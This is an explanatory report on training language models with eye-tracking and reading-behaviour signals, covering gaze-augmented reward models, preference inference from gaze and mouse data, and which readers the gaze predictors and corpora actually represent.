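# Whose reading counts when reading behaviour is used to train language models

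## How reading is measured and turned into a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first from large amounts of text and then from people's judgements of their answers. The judgement is usually a rating, in which someone reads two answers and marks the better one. Since 2024, several research groups have tried reading behaviour as another source of training signal. They record or predict where readers' eyes stop in a text, how long they stay there and how often they turn back, and use the result to train a model or steer its choice of words. Such a measure is a processing-based signal, meaning that it captures how a person processes a text while reading it, whereas a rating is given afterwards.

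Readers differ, so it matters who supplies the signal. A word that a native English speaker reads without pausing may slow down someone who learned the language at school, and a chemist and a beginner will pause at different places on the same page. A model trained on a signal from one group may therefore learn that group's idea of clear writing. How serious this risk is depends on how the readers differ. To understand why, readers of this report need to know what eye trackers measure and how reading times in milliseconds become a training signal.

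### Eye movements over one sentence

As Javal observed in 1878, readers' eyes move along a line of print in jumps. The jumps are called saccades, and the rests between them are called fixations. For readers of English, the average fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds (ms), and the typical saccade lasts 20 to 35 ms and moves the eyes seven to nine letters forward, according to *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading* (Schotter and Dillon, 2025). Readers take in almost no visual information during a saccade. The eyes have to jump because sharp vision covers only a small area around the point of gaze, though readers do pick up some information from the neighbouring letters. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on research in which this range extends three or four letters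 to the left of the fixation and 14 or 15 to the right.

A 1982 experiment by Frazier and Rayner used the sentence "While Mary bathed the baby spat up on the bed." Most people first assume that Mary bathed the baby, then have to revise that reading when they reach "spat". One reader's eyes might move as follows (the times are invented).

| Word | Fixations in order | First-pass reading time | Total reading time |
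|---|---|---|---|
| While | 1st, 210 ms | 210 | 210 |
| Mary | 2nd, 205 ms | 205 | 205 |
| bathed | 3rd, 240 ms; 6th, 260 ms | 240 | 500 |
| the | none | – | – |
| baby | 4th, 230 ms | 230 | 230 |
| spat | 5th, 310 ms; 7th, 200 ms | 310 | 510 |
| up | none | – | – |
| on | 8th, 190 ms | 190 | 190 |
| the | none | – | – |
| bed | 9th, 280 ms | 280 | 280 |

First-pass reading time is the time spent on a word before the eye leaves it for the first time. Total reading time adds every later visit, so "bathed" goes from 240 to 500 ms. The jump from "spat" back to "bathed" is a regression. Go-past time runs from the first arrival at a word until the eyes move beyond it to the right. For "spat" it is 770 ms, because it includes the return to "bathed". The reader skipped three of the ten words, which is the usual rate in English. One saccade in eight went backwards, which is within the 10 to 15 per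 cent that Schotter and Dillon report.

Researchers interpret these events as signs of effort. Readers fixate longer on rare, long or unexpected words and are more likely to skip short, common and predictable ones. They skip "the" about half the time. Regressions often mean that the reader could not fit a word into the sentence as understood so far. Total reading time includes rereading, so researchers use it to measure later and more deliberate processing than first-pass time captures.

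None of these interpretations is secure. Most regressions go back only a word or two to correct a jump that overshot, and a long one may be a search for a misread word, a way of buying time or an effort to fix the text in memory. Even first-pass time has more than one standard interpretation. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, treat it as a measure of early processing that responds mainly to features of the single word, while *Segmented relations between online reading behaviors, text properties, and reader–text interactions* links it to sentence structure and to predictability in context. Schotter and Dillon warn against tying any one measure to any one mental process. Their warning also applies to training, because a model that learns to shorten first-pass times has not necessarily made its text clearer.

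Part of what slows a reader can be worked out from the text alone. Surprisal puts a number on how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the words before it)

Suppose a language model that has seen "While Mary bathed the baby" gives "spat" one chance in 1,024. The surprisal of "spat" is then 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with one chance in four has a surprisal of 2 bits. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) had 638 adults read newspaper articles. The average word in those articles had a surprisal of 5.01 bits, about that of a word with one chance in 32. Of all the text measures they tried, surprisal tended to be the best predictor of how easily people read.

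"Easily" there refers only to reading ease, which is how little effort a text takes while someone is reading it. Comprehension is what the reader has understood by the end. A person can read a page with little effort and still miss its point.

### From preferences to a reward

The usual way to train on ratings starts with a reward model, a model that gives each response a score r, in such a way that responses people prefer get higher scores. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

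P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred to B whether their scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Only the difference r(A) − r(B) matters, as dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) shows. Training the reward model lowers −log P(chosen response), which is 0.31 if the response people chose scores 2 and the other scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

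Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that needs no separate reward model. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) explains that DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry form but scores a response by how much more probable it is under the model in training than under a frozen copy of the original model.

### Three routes from reading to training

Gaze can be an additional input to a reward model. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design as GazeReward, and Lee and colleagues have since extended it. A small network turns the reading times for each token (a word or piece of a word) into vectors of the kind the reward model already uses for text, and the reward model receives both. Lee and colleagues first spread each token's time over its neighbours, to imitate the way vision reaches past the fixated word. On one preference dataset, the reward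 model correctly predicted 74.8 per cent of human choices with this spreading and 69.2 per cent without it. The learned spread mostly reached further to the right than to the left, as human vision does, but its size varied a good deal between runs, and in one of four set-ups the two sides were nearly equal. The reward model is still trained to predict people's ratings, and gaze only helps it do so.

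Reading behaviour can also supply the preferences, or determine how much each part of a response counts. Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, proposed eye tracking as feedback for DPO in a task where a model had to write with a given sentiment. Only 1 to 3 per cent of chatbot users ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried inferring preferences from reading behaviour outside the laboratory. They had 59 online workers question chatbots while a webcam estimated their gaze and the page logged their mouse movements, then trained a classifier to predict from these data which of two responses the worker preferred. The classifier was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for models that used only the text. Using the predicted preferences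 in DPO nearly tripled the improvement in eight language models. Much of the benefit came from the mouse data, because people need the mouse to scroll through long responses. Gaze helped mainly with short ones.

Weighting works differently. A reward model normally hands out one number for a whole response, which leaves the language model to find out which words earned it. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, divide that number among the tokens according to predicted total reading time:

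reward for token i = R × exp(t(i)) / (sum of exp(t(j)) over all tokens j)

Here R is the reward for the whole response and t(i) is the predicted time on token i. A token whose predicted time is one unit longer than another's gets about 2.7 times as much of the reward. This gives verbs and nouns a larger share and words like "the" a smaller one. Training converged in 22 steps instead of 41 with one language model and in 31 instead of 53 with another, with little change in the final quality. Bondar and colleagues add a term to the DPO objective instead of changing the reward. They used recordings of people reading pairs of sentences, one grammatical and the other not. The new term pushes the model to represent the two sentences more differently when readers' gaze differed more between them.

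The remaining approach leaves the language model unchanged. In Säuberli and colleagues' gaze-guided text generation, the language model proposes candidates for the next word, and a second model predicts how long readers would spend on each. The user sets a weight that shifts the choice towards words with shorter or longer predicted reading times.

Reading time means different things in these methods. Chang and colleagues start from the observation that people spend longer on a response they like. Galliamov and colleagues treat a long reading time as a sign that a token is important, so the token gets more reward. In gaze-guided generation, a long reading time indicates effort, and anyone who wants easy text sets the weight to avoid it. A slow reader's times might therefore count as interest in one system and effort in another.

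### Why most systems predict gaze

Chang and colleagues used real gaze, as did Bondar and colleagues for most of their data. The other systems mostly use a gaze predictor, a model that takes text alone and predicts how readers' eyes would move over it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues give three reasons: accurate eye trackers are expensive, no one is using one when a chatbot has to score a new response, and gaze recordings raise privacy concerns. Preference datasets contain thousands of responses without gaze recordings, and a predictor can fill in the missing gaze for all of them with little compute. The predictors that Galliamov and colleagues used have at most 125 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the language model being trained.

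Predictors learn from corpora of recorded reading. The largest for native readers of English is *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025), which covers 360 people and 2.6 million words, more than all earlier public corpora of its kind combined. Säuberli and colleagues trained their predictor on *EMTeC*, in which 107 native speakers read machine-written text. On texts held back from training, it explained 35.5 per cent of the variation in first-pass reading time, compared with 31.4 per cent for a simple regression using only word length and word frequency. Most of what the predictor explains can therefore be put down to longer and rarer words taking longer to read.

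Predicting reading behaviour also changes whose reading the training signal reflects. The predictor's only input is the text, so its output cannot contain anything about the person who will eventually read the response. Anything it adds to the text comes from patterns it learned from the people in the recordings. If those people were all of one kind, the output reflects how that kind of person reads.

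### Speed, sensitivity and order

Whether that matters depends on how groups of readers differ, and a small formula makes the possibilities plain. Let a reader's average time per word on a text be

time = b + s₁ × x₁ + s₂ × x₂ + …

where b is the reader's own baseline, the x's are properties of the text such as average word length and average sentence length, and each s is the sensitivity of the reader's group to that property, in milliseconds per unit. The statistical models that Säuberli and colleagues fit to their recordings have this form, with a baseline for each reader and effects of word length and of how widely known a word is. It is a simplification, since an unknown word may cost far more than its length suggests, but it is enough to separate three cases that are easy to run together.

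Now let the same reader compare two responses, A and B:

time on A − time on B = s₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + s₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + …

Taking the difference between a reader's times on two responses removes the reader's baseline. Someone who is 60 ms slower on every word of every text is 60 ms per word slower on both responses, so the difference stays the same. A speed difference of this kind therefore doesn't affect comparisons between responses. It doesn't affect the reward formula of Galliamov and colleagues either, because adding a constant to every token's time leaves each token's share unchanged.

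Sensitivities do not cancel. Suppose A has words of 5.5 letters on average and sentences of 12 words, while B has words of 4.5 letters and sentences of 22 words. Four invented readers would fare like this:

| Reader | Baseline (ms) | Cost per letter (ms) | Cost per word of sentence length (ms) | Time on A | Time on B | Easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reader | 200 | 10 | 2 | 279 | 289 | A |
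| Slower throughout | 260 | 10 | 2 | 339 | 349 | A |
| Twice as sensitive to both properties | 200 | 20 | 4 | 358 | 378 | A |
| More sensitive to word length only | 200 | 30 | 2 | 389 | 379 | B |

The last reader disagrees with the rest about which response is easier. This order difference is the harmful case, because a model that learns from the reference reader will be rewarded for giving the last reader the harder text. The order depends on the relative size of a reader's sensitivities. The reader who is twice as sensitive to everything finds the gap between A and B twice as wide but still finds A easier. A's words are one letter longer and its sentences ten words shorter, so A is easier for any reader who is slowed less than ten times as much by an extra letter as by an extra word of sentence length. That ratio is 5 for the reference reader and 15 for the last reader. If the responses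 differed only in word length, two groups that both slow down on longer words would always agree on which was easier.

Readers who rank texts in the same order can still differ in sensitivity. If a system combines several readers' measurements into one score, the readers with the widest gaps between texts can dominate it.

The harmless case depends on two conditions. First, the measure has to be time per word. If a system adds up time over a whole response, the reader's baseline is counted once for every word, so a slow reader's total rises faster with length. Second, the same person has to read both texts. In the study by Bondar and colleagues, each reader saw only one sentence of a pair, so their method subtracts one person's gaze measures from another's. Unless those measures are first standardised for each reader, the result includes the difference between the two people's reading habits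 as well as the effect of the bad grammar.

Real groups differ in sensitivity. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared newspaper articles with versions that language teachers had simplified, native readers read the simplified text 12 ms per word faster and non-native readers 32 ms per word faster. Both groups, on average, found the same version easier. This does not show that groups rarely rank texts differently, because the teachers' versions had shorter words, shorter sentences and lower surprisal all at once. Any group that dislikes long words and long sentences must find those versions easier. Only pairs in which these properties conflict, like A and B above, can show whether two groups would choose differently.

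People hold four different views of these signals. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues state that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires and annotation, does not suffer from human biases. An opposing view is that the signals carry the norms of the people recorded, and that a model then passes those people's habits on to everyone else. Others object that easy reading is the wrong target for any reader, because effort can be part of understanding. The fourth view is that each reader needs their own signal. Säuberli and colleagues lean towards this view when they suggest retraining the predictor for other groups or single readers.

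## The view that reading signals are less biased than ratings

The case for reading signals starts with complaints about ratings. Careful rating is expensive, and people often disagree about the same output, which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute to differences in interpretation, expertise and bias. In a study by Chang and colleagues, online workers preferred a chatbot's current response to its previous one 70 per cent of the time and rarely changed their scores within a session. When two workers scored the same responses, the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.25 in one comparison and 0.35 in another. Asking for more ratings is not an easy solution, because frequent requests can make users less satisfied.

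Ratings also come late, since people give explicit feedback after they have reviewed the output, as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues point out. By then a rater has had time to wonder which answer a sensible person should prefer, or which one the employer wants. Eye movements leave much less room for that, because readers move their eyes about four times a second, too often to plan each movement for effect. This is the reasoning behind the claim that eye tracking "does not suffer from human biases".

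A preference is also incomplete, because it records which of two texts someone chose but not how strongly they preferred it. Bondar and colleagues used gaze to fill this gap. Earlier experiments had found that readers' eye movements vary with the place, type and severity of an error. An agreement error tends to cause quick regressions and longer first fixations, whereas an odd meaning mostly lengthens later measures such as total reading time.

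These arguments apply to only one kind of bias. People may report something other than what they experienced, out of politeness or haste, and recording their eye movements avoids relying on their reports. But the people who supply the data may also differ from the people who will use the system, and replacing ratings with eye movements doesn't correct that. If the data come from thirty chemists, for example, their eye movements represent beginners no better than their opinions do.

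### How GazeReward works

GazeReward, the system for which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues made the claim, uses gaze predicted by models instead of recorded by an eye tracker. The team started from two existing datasets of rated chatbot responses, OASST1, in which volunteers had ranked the replies, and HelpSteer2, in which annotators had scored them for helpfulness. Nobody had recorded how these people read, so the team generated the gaze data with two predictors, whose weights stayed fixed while the reward model trained. The smaller predictor has 17.5 million parameters and outputs total reading time for each token. The larger has 125 million and outputs five measures: first fixation duration, go-past time, total reading time, number of fixations and the proportion of readers who fixated the word. Both take the same input as the reward model, a prompt followed by a response.

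The predictors and the reward model split words into tokens differently, so the team had to move the values from one set of tokens to the other. For "astrophotography", the smaller predictor gave 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16, in its own units, for three tokens. The reward model splits the word into five, and each of these received a fifth of the total, or 6.58. The team tried two ways of combining the gaze vectors, e, which a small trainable network made from these values, with the text vectors, h:

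concatenated input = start marker, e₁ … e_w, end marker, h₁ … hₙ

added input = h₁ + e₁, h₂ + e₂, … hₙ + eₙ

After that, the reward model trained on the ratings in the usual way.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report that adding gaze data to a Llama 3 8B reward model raised accuracy from 65.5 to 71.5 per cent on OASST1, using five concatenated features, and from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent on HelpSteer2, using added total reading times. Across both datasets, three base models and every way of adding gaze that they tried, all 30 averages were above the text-only baseline. This consistency is the best evidence for the system. The individual gains are less secure because the test sets contain only 416 and 364 pairs, so the two gains above amount to about 25 and 33 more pairs judged correctly. Of these two gains, only the one on HelpSteer2 is marked as statistically significant. On OASST1, the text-only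 score varied by 2.1 points over three runs.

Lee and colleagues later reran the test with the smaller predictor and concatenated input. Over six runs on OASST1 they averaged 69.2 per cent, almost the same as the original 69.3, but with a standard deviation of 4.9 points instead of 0.6. They report no text-only model, so we cannot tell from their rerun whether gaze caused the gain. Their own improvement was to spread each token's time over its neighbours, and it depended little on imitating human vision. The lopsided spread that imitates it gave 74.8 per cent, and spreading the time equally far to the left and right gave 74.2. They suspect that spreading steadied the training by smoothing out noisy predictions.

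Galliamov and colleagues used this kind of reward model in full reinforcement learning. With gaze, training converged in 28 steps instead of 41 for one language model and in 29 instead of 53 for another. They then scored the responses with a reward model that had not been used in training. The first language model scored 1.19 with gaze and 1.09 without it, and the second scored 1.10 with gaze and 1.21 without it. These differences were too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

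None of these accuracies measures bias. A reward model is accurate when it agrees with the raters, so if the raters favour long or flattering answers, an accurate model will too. A signal free of the raters' biases might even lower the accuracy. Showing that gaze is less biased than ratings requires a standard other than ratings, such as whether readers can answer questions about the text afterwards.

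### Predicted gaze is a function of the text

Let x be the prompt and response, and f the frozen predictor. The reward is then

r = h(x, f(x))

where h stands for everything the reward model does with its input. Because f is fixed, h(x, f(x)) is just another function of x. Two people who disagree about the same pair of responses get the same predicted gaze and the same rewards.

Predicted reading times are computed from the text alone, but they can still raise the reward model's accuracy if it would struggle to work them out from the 6,567 pairs in the OASST1 training set. Someone learning to estimate the price of floor tiles from a room's length and width will learn faster if they also get the area, although the area adds no information about the room. Predicted reading times may help in this way by marking the words that carry most of the content. Using them means assuming that whoever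 reads a response will read it as the people in the predictor's recordings would have, because the predictions include no evidence from anyone who read the response itself.

Most kinds of readers may well slow down on long and rare words, which would make the assumption a good one and explain the gains. But this defends the signal's usefulness, and an assumption can raise average accuracy while being wrong about a particular group. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues come close to conceding this in their impact statement, where they warn that biases in gaze predictors "inevitably reflect aspects of their training data". Their claim about human biases might still hold for recorded gaze, which GazeReward does not use.

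Much of a gaze predictor's output depends on the word's part of speech. When Galliamov and colleagues averaged predicted gaze by part of speech, verbs scored 0.27, nouns 0.23 and adjectives 0.14, while determiners such as "the" scored 0.04 and the word "to" 0.01. They summed the values of each word's tokens, so words that split into many tokens would also tend to score higher. Software that labels parts of speech could produce similar weights without data from any reader. Their method also builds on an earlier one that divides the reward among tokens using the reward model's own attention weights, which set how strongly the model draws on each token. The earlier method also sped up training, without human gaze data, and Galliamov and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

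### Separating gaze from word length and frequency

GazeReward compared its reward model only with the same model without gaze. The version with gaze had slightly more parameters, about half a million in the small network according to Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, and in the concatenated design it also had a longer input. Either difference could have helped a little. More seriously, the gaze data may have helped by indicating which words are long or rare, in which case any other source of that information would have worked as well.

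A fair control would leave the design alone and change only the numbers that go into the small network. Instead of predicted reading times, it would receive each word's length and its frequency in ordinary English. If accuracy rose just as much, gaze would deserve no credit. A full set of controls would add one ingredient at a time:

| Numbers given to the small network | What a gain over the row above would mean |
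|---|---|
| None (text only) | – |
| Random numbers | Extra parameters or a longer input help |
| Word length and frequency | Simple properties of words help |
| The same, plus surprisal | Predictability in context helps |
| The same, plus predicted reading times | The predictor has learned something about readers that these properties miss |
| The same, plus the rater's own recorded reading times | The rater's reading adds evidence that the text does not contain |

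The last row needs gaze from people who are judging chatbot responses, which laboratory datasets such as OASST-ETC have begun to provide.

Predicted reading times may not have much left to add by the fifth row. The predictor that Säuberli and colleagues trained, which is not one of GazeReward's two, explained only about four percentage points more of the variation in reading time than word length and frequency did. Researchers could also isolate the remainder directly, with a regression analysis of the predictor's output:

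predicted time = a + b × word length + c × log frequency + e

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the data, and e is the part of the predicted time that length and frequency do not explain. If a reward model given only e kept most of its gain, it would have learned something from gaze.

Such a comparison needs more data than GazeReward had. If exactly one of the two reward models is right on a fifth of the test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(0.2/n), where n is the number of pairs. For the 416 pairs of OASST1, that is 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap of six points but not one of two. A standard error of one point would take about 2,000 pairs.

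### Evidence from recorded gaze

The objection that predicted gaze is only a function of the text does not apply when real people have read the texts. For *AlEYEgnment*, Bondar and colleagues used CoLAGaze, a set of recordings in which 42 people read sentences from 153 pairs. They kept the 38 readers with good calibration, who supplied 5,814 readings. The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to pick the grammatical sentence in each pair. The term they added to DPO is a product:

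gaze term = cos(h₁, h₀) × ‖g₁ − g₀‖

The first factor measures how similar the model's vectors for the two sentences are, from −1 to 1. The second is the distance between the gaze measures of someone who read the grammatical sentence and someone who read the other. Suppose two pairs of sentences both have a similarity of 0.9, but the gaze distance is 2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying the factors gives 1.8 and 0.45. Training lowers the sum of these terms, and reducing the similarity of the first pair, which readers treated more differently, lowers it four times as much as the same reduction for the second.

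At test time the model had to classify single sentences as grammatical or not, with no gaze data. Some sentences resembled those in training and others differed substantially:

| Training | Accuracy on similar sentences (%) | Accuracy on different sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| DPO, text only | 72.6 | 67.2 |
| DPO with the similarity factor but no gaze | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| DPO with all recorded gaze measures | 80.2 | 79.3 |
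| DPO with fixation and saccade counts only, averaged over readers | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| The same, plus synthetic gaze for 30 more pairs | 76.2 | 73.5 |

Text-only DPO made the model worse, perhaps because 153 pairs are too few. The similarity factor alone returned it to about its starting performance, and recorded gaze added 3.9 and 5.6 points. This is better evidence than GazeReward's that reading behaviour contains information the labels lack. Synthetic gaze made almost no difference, as one would expect if predictors add no new evidence, although the synthetic set was small and contained no durations.

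Multiplying by the gaze distance changes the term's overall strength as well as which pairs it affects most. Shuffling the distances among the sentence pairs would be a useful further control, because it would preserve the strength but break the link to reading. If the shuffled version did as well, the improvement would not have come from the reading data.

Even the use of this recorded gaze depended on human judgement, because Bondar and colleagues chose the gaze measures that best predicted whether a sentence was labelled acceptable in the corpus. They also define acceptability by the norms of a particular language variety. A reader whose dialect allows a construction may pass over it without slowing down, and a model trained on that reader's gaze would learn a different rule.

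Chatbot answers are a harder test, and Chang and colleagues provide the main one in their dataset IFLLM, published in June 2026. Their workers chose topics they wanted to know more about, asked at least three questions on each and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 tasks they compared two responses side by side, while the website logged their gaze and mouse position about ten times a second. The researchers tried classifiers with and without each kind of data, and after DPO another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10:

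| Source of preferences | Accuracy of predictions (%) | Gain in answer score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 55.5 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour classifier with gaze but no mouse data | 60.9 | 0.11 |
| Behaviour classifier with mouse but no gaze data | 62.7 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour classifier with both | 64.2 | 0.19 |
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy by 1.5 points, or about ten of the 695 comparisons. Some of the total gain may also come from how Chang and colleagues selected features. They picked the 50 most useful ones with a model trained on all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. When they used every feature, accuracy was 60.7 per cent.

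The results in the last column are more damaging to the view. The near-tripling of the improvement, from 0.12 to 0.35, came from the classifier without gaze features. Adding gaze cut the improvement to 0.19, even though the classifier became slightly more accurate. The drop is about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance, but it gives no support to gaze. Chang and colleagues suspect that the classifier fitted noise in the webcam data, which hurt long answers most. In a small check on 30 prompts, human judges found that training with both signals improved one model's answers and that training with the text classifier did not, but they did not assess the version without gaze.

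In the bottom row, the workers' stated choices made worse training data than predictions from their mouse movements. A supporter might cite this result instead, but it isn't a clean comparison of behaviour with ratings. The predictions came with a confidence level and trained the models through a variant of DPO that uses it, while the stated choices had none. Chang and colleagues attribute the stated choices' weak result to this difference. The classifier that made the predictions had also learned from those same stated choices.

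Gaze data has its own biases. The workers read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one. On the right they looked most at the opening words, while on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few. A system that treated longer reading time as a sign of preference would therefore favour the right-hand response unless it balanced the positions. Although nobody can plan every fixation, a paid worker can easily fake diligence by leaving a page open or scrolling to the bottom.

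Chang and colleagues tried to screen out such workers. They required a minimum calibration accuracy of 70 per cent, then checked how much of each person's gaze fell inside the response boxes and what share of the characters the person had viewed. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one of these thresholds. After checking for weak or non-committal summaries of the conversations, the researchers removed 24 people and 9.4 per cent of the tasks. These checks are sensible, but they select people partly by how they read. Someone who skims because the topic is easy, or gives up because it is hard, can look much like someone who is not trying. In addition, 27 people completed 80 per cent of the tasks, so the classifier learned mostly from the habits of a few dozen experienced online workers whose webcams could track their eyes.

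## Who was recorded, who was left out, and how readers were averaged

Critics of the claim that gaze is free of human bias argue that reading data carries the norms of the people recorded. Eye movements do contain information about the reader as well as the text. *EMTeC* cites studies that use them to detect dyslexia and others that use them to estimate how well someone knows the language. It also cites evidence that how well surprisal fits reading times depends on the readers' cognitive group. For GazeReward, it is possible to work out roughly whose reading habits the predictors learned.

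### The people behind GazeReward's predictors

The smaller of GazeReward's two predictors, which Huang and Hollenstein published in 2023, was trained on the Dundee, GECO, ZuCo 1.0 and ZuCo 2.0 corpora. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained the larger one first on the Provo corpus and then on the two ZuCo corpora, using the method from Li and Rudzicz's *TorontoCL at CMCL 2021 Shared Task* (2021). Säuberli and colleagues trained the predictor for their text generator on the EMTeC corpus.

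| Corpus | Readers | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 10 native English speakers and 10 native French speakers | Newspaper articles |
| GECO | 14 English monolinguals and 19 Dutch–English bilinguals; psychology students aged 18 to 36, none with a reported language or reading impairment | A novel by Agatha Christie |
| ZuCo 1.0 | 12 healthy adults, native English speakers, all right-handed, with a mean age of 37.5 | Sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia |
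| ZuCo 2.0 | 18 healthy adults, native English speakers | Sentences from Wikipedia |
| Provo | 84 people | 55 short passages on various topics |
| EMTeC | 107 native English speakers | Machine-written stories, poems, news articles and other texts |

Cop, Dirix and colleagues (2016), in *Presenting GECO*, recorded readers at two universities. The 14 in Southampton spoke only English. The 19 in Ghent had started learning English at age 11 on average, and read half of the novel in Dutch and half in English. Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018), in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*, recorded brain activity as well as gaze in 12 people, who were older than GECO's readers. *Fast and Slow Rhythms of Naturalistic Reading* reports their ages and handedness. Hollenstein, Troendle and colleagues (2019) added 18 more people in *ZuCo 2.0*. *Reading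 Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data* (2021) describes all 30 as healthy native speakers.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list 20 people for Dundee, but ten of them were the French speakers. Hollenstein, Chersoni and colleagues (2021), in *CMCL 2021 Shared Task on Eye-Tracking Prediction*, count ten for the English articles. For GECO, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list 23, which matches neither the 14 monolinguals nor the 33 readers in total. It may be the number of people who read any one English sentence, since nine or ten of the bilinguals read each half of the novel in English alongside the 14 monolinguals. The smaller predictor therefore learned from 54 people if its makers left out the bilinguals and from 73 if they included them. The larger one learned from 114.

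Even these totals make the predictors look better than they are, because the readers did not contribute equally. Li and Rudzicz built their predictor for a contest whose organisers averaged each measure over everyone who had read the sentence, so each word became one training example, however many people had read it. The next table gives shares estimated from the sizes of the corpora, counting each word once. For ZuCo, it uses the word counts in *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* to split the contest data between the two recordings.

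| Corpus | Most readers behind any one word | Share of the smaller predictor's words (%) | Share of the larger predictor's words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 10 | 46 | 0 |
| GECO | 14, or 24 with the bilinguals | 43 | 0 |
| ZuCo 1.0 | 12 | 5 | 57 |
| ZuCo 2.0 | 18 | 5 | 29 |
| Provo | 84 | 0 | 15 |

Twelve people supplied more than half of the larger predictor's examples. Provo's 84 readers are three-quarters of the people whose reading trained it, but they supplied only about a seventh of the words. The predictor was trained on their data first, then adjusted using the ZuCo data. Almost nine-tenths of the smaller predictor's words come from ten people who read newspaper text and a few dozen psychology students who read a detective novel. The novel is also easy, which gives readers few occasions to differ in how they read it. It scores 81 on Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula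 on which 100 is about the easiest, and its sentences average fewer than 11 words.

The ratings that gaze was supposed to improve on came from a far larger group. OASST1, one of GazeReward's two preference datasets, drew on more than 13,500 volunteers worldwide. Fewer of them will have worked on the English conversations that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used, and volunteers for an AI project don't represent people in general. Still, the concern that ratings reflect a narrow group applies more strongly to a gaze signal from 54 or 114 people.

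The published accuracy of these predictors does not show how accurate they would be for readers who were not recorded. The contest organisers shuffled 990 ZuCo sentences, set aside 190 for testing, and averaged both parts over the same readers. Huang and Hollenstein held out a random quarter of their data, and Säuberli and colleagues held out a fifth of their texts. These tests measure accuracy on new sentences for readers already in the training data. A team would have to keep some readers out of the training data to measure accuracy on new readers.

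### Where unusual readers drop out

The pool of readers narrows mostly during recruitment. Eye trackers are at universities, so students and graduates hear about the studies. Säuberli and colleagues found their 24 test readers mainly through university mailing lists and courses. *Text reading in English as a second language* set out to include varied readers, and its 543 non-native readers have 12 different first languages, but all of them are university students.

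Taking part also takes hours, which gives people who find reading exhausting a reason not to volunteer. ZuCo 1.0 required four to six hours of reading per person, and GECO gave participants course credit or money for four sessions of an hour and a half each.

Health and reading criteria narrow the group further. None of GECO's readers reported a language or reading impairment, and ZuCo's were healthy. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), the people who read chatbot answers reported no neurological or psychiatric history and no medication. Self-reports miss people who have never been diagnosed, so these corpora may include a few readers with undiagnosed dyslexia, though the number is unknown.

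A small sample can leave out some kinds of reader even when nobody is screened out. If one reader in 20 has a trait that changes how they read, the chance that a random group of n readers includes nobody with that trait is 0.95 to the power n. That is 54 per cent for a group of 12 and about 1 per cent for a group of 84. The corpus with the most influence on the larger predictor has 12 readers, so it is about as likely as not to include nobody with a given trait this common.

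Researchers sometimes record readers but leave their data out of training. The CELER corpus contains recordings of native and non-native readers of English news sentences, but *Eyettention II* trained its predictor only on the 69 native readers. Including the non-native readers would have taken no extra laboratory time.

Trimming removes individual reading times and leaves the person in. Cop and colleagues dropped fixations shorter than 100 ms, then removed every reading time more than 2.5 standard deviations from that reader's own mean. Since each reader has their own limit, a slow reader stays in the data. What disappears is the reader's longest stops. Take an invented reader who averages 260 ms per word with a standard deviation of 130 ms, close to the figures for total reading time among GECO's monolinguals:

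upper limit = 260 + 2.5 × 130 = 585 ms

lower limit = 260 − 2.5 × 130 = −65 ms

Reading times cannot be negative, so for this reader the rule removes only long ones. If the reader spent 700 ms on "strychnine", the poison in the novel, the statistics would exclude that time. Cop and colleagues made these cuts for their own analysis, and the public files still contain the short fixations, so a team training a predictor can choose different cuts.

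Huang and Hollenstein reduced the influence of long stops in another way. As Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe it, they divided the durations in each corpus by the corpus mean, sorted the results into groups of nearly equal size and kept only the group number. The division removes overall speed differences between corpora, which do no harm in comparisons anyway. The grouping discards more information. With ten groups, a word that took 600 ms and one that took 2,000 ms would both score 10 if both were in the slowest tenth, so the predictor could not learn that the second word had caused far more trouble.

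The last step is averaging across readers. The contest organisers did this before any team saw the data, and OASST-ETC did it "to mitigate individual differences and yield a more consistent signal". After averaging, a word that slowed everyone a little can look the same as one that made a few people stop.

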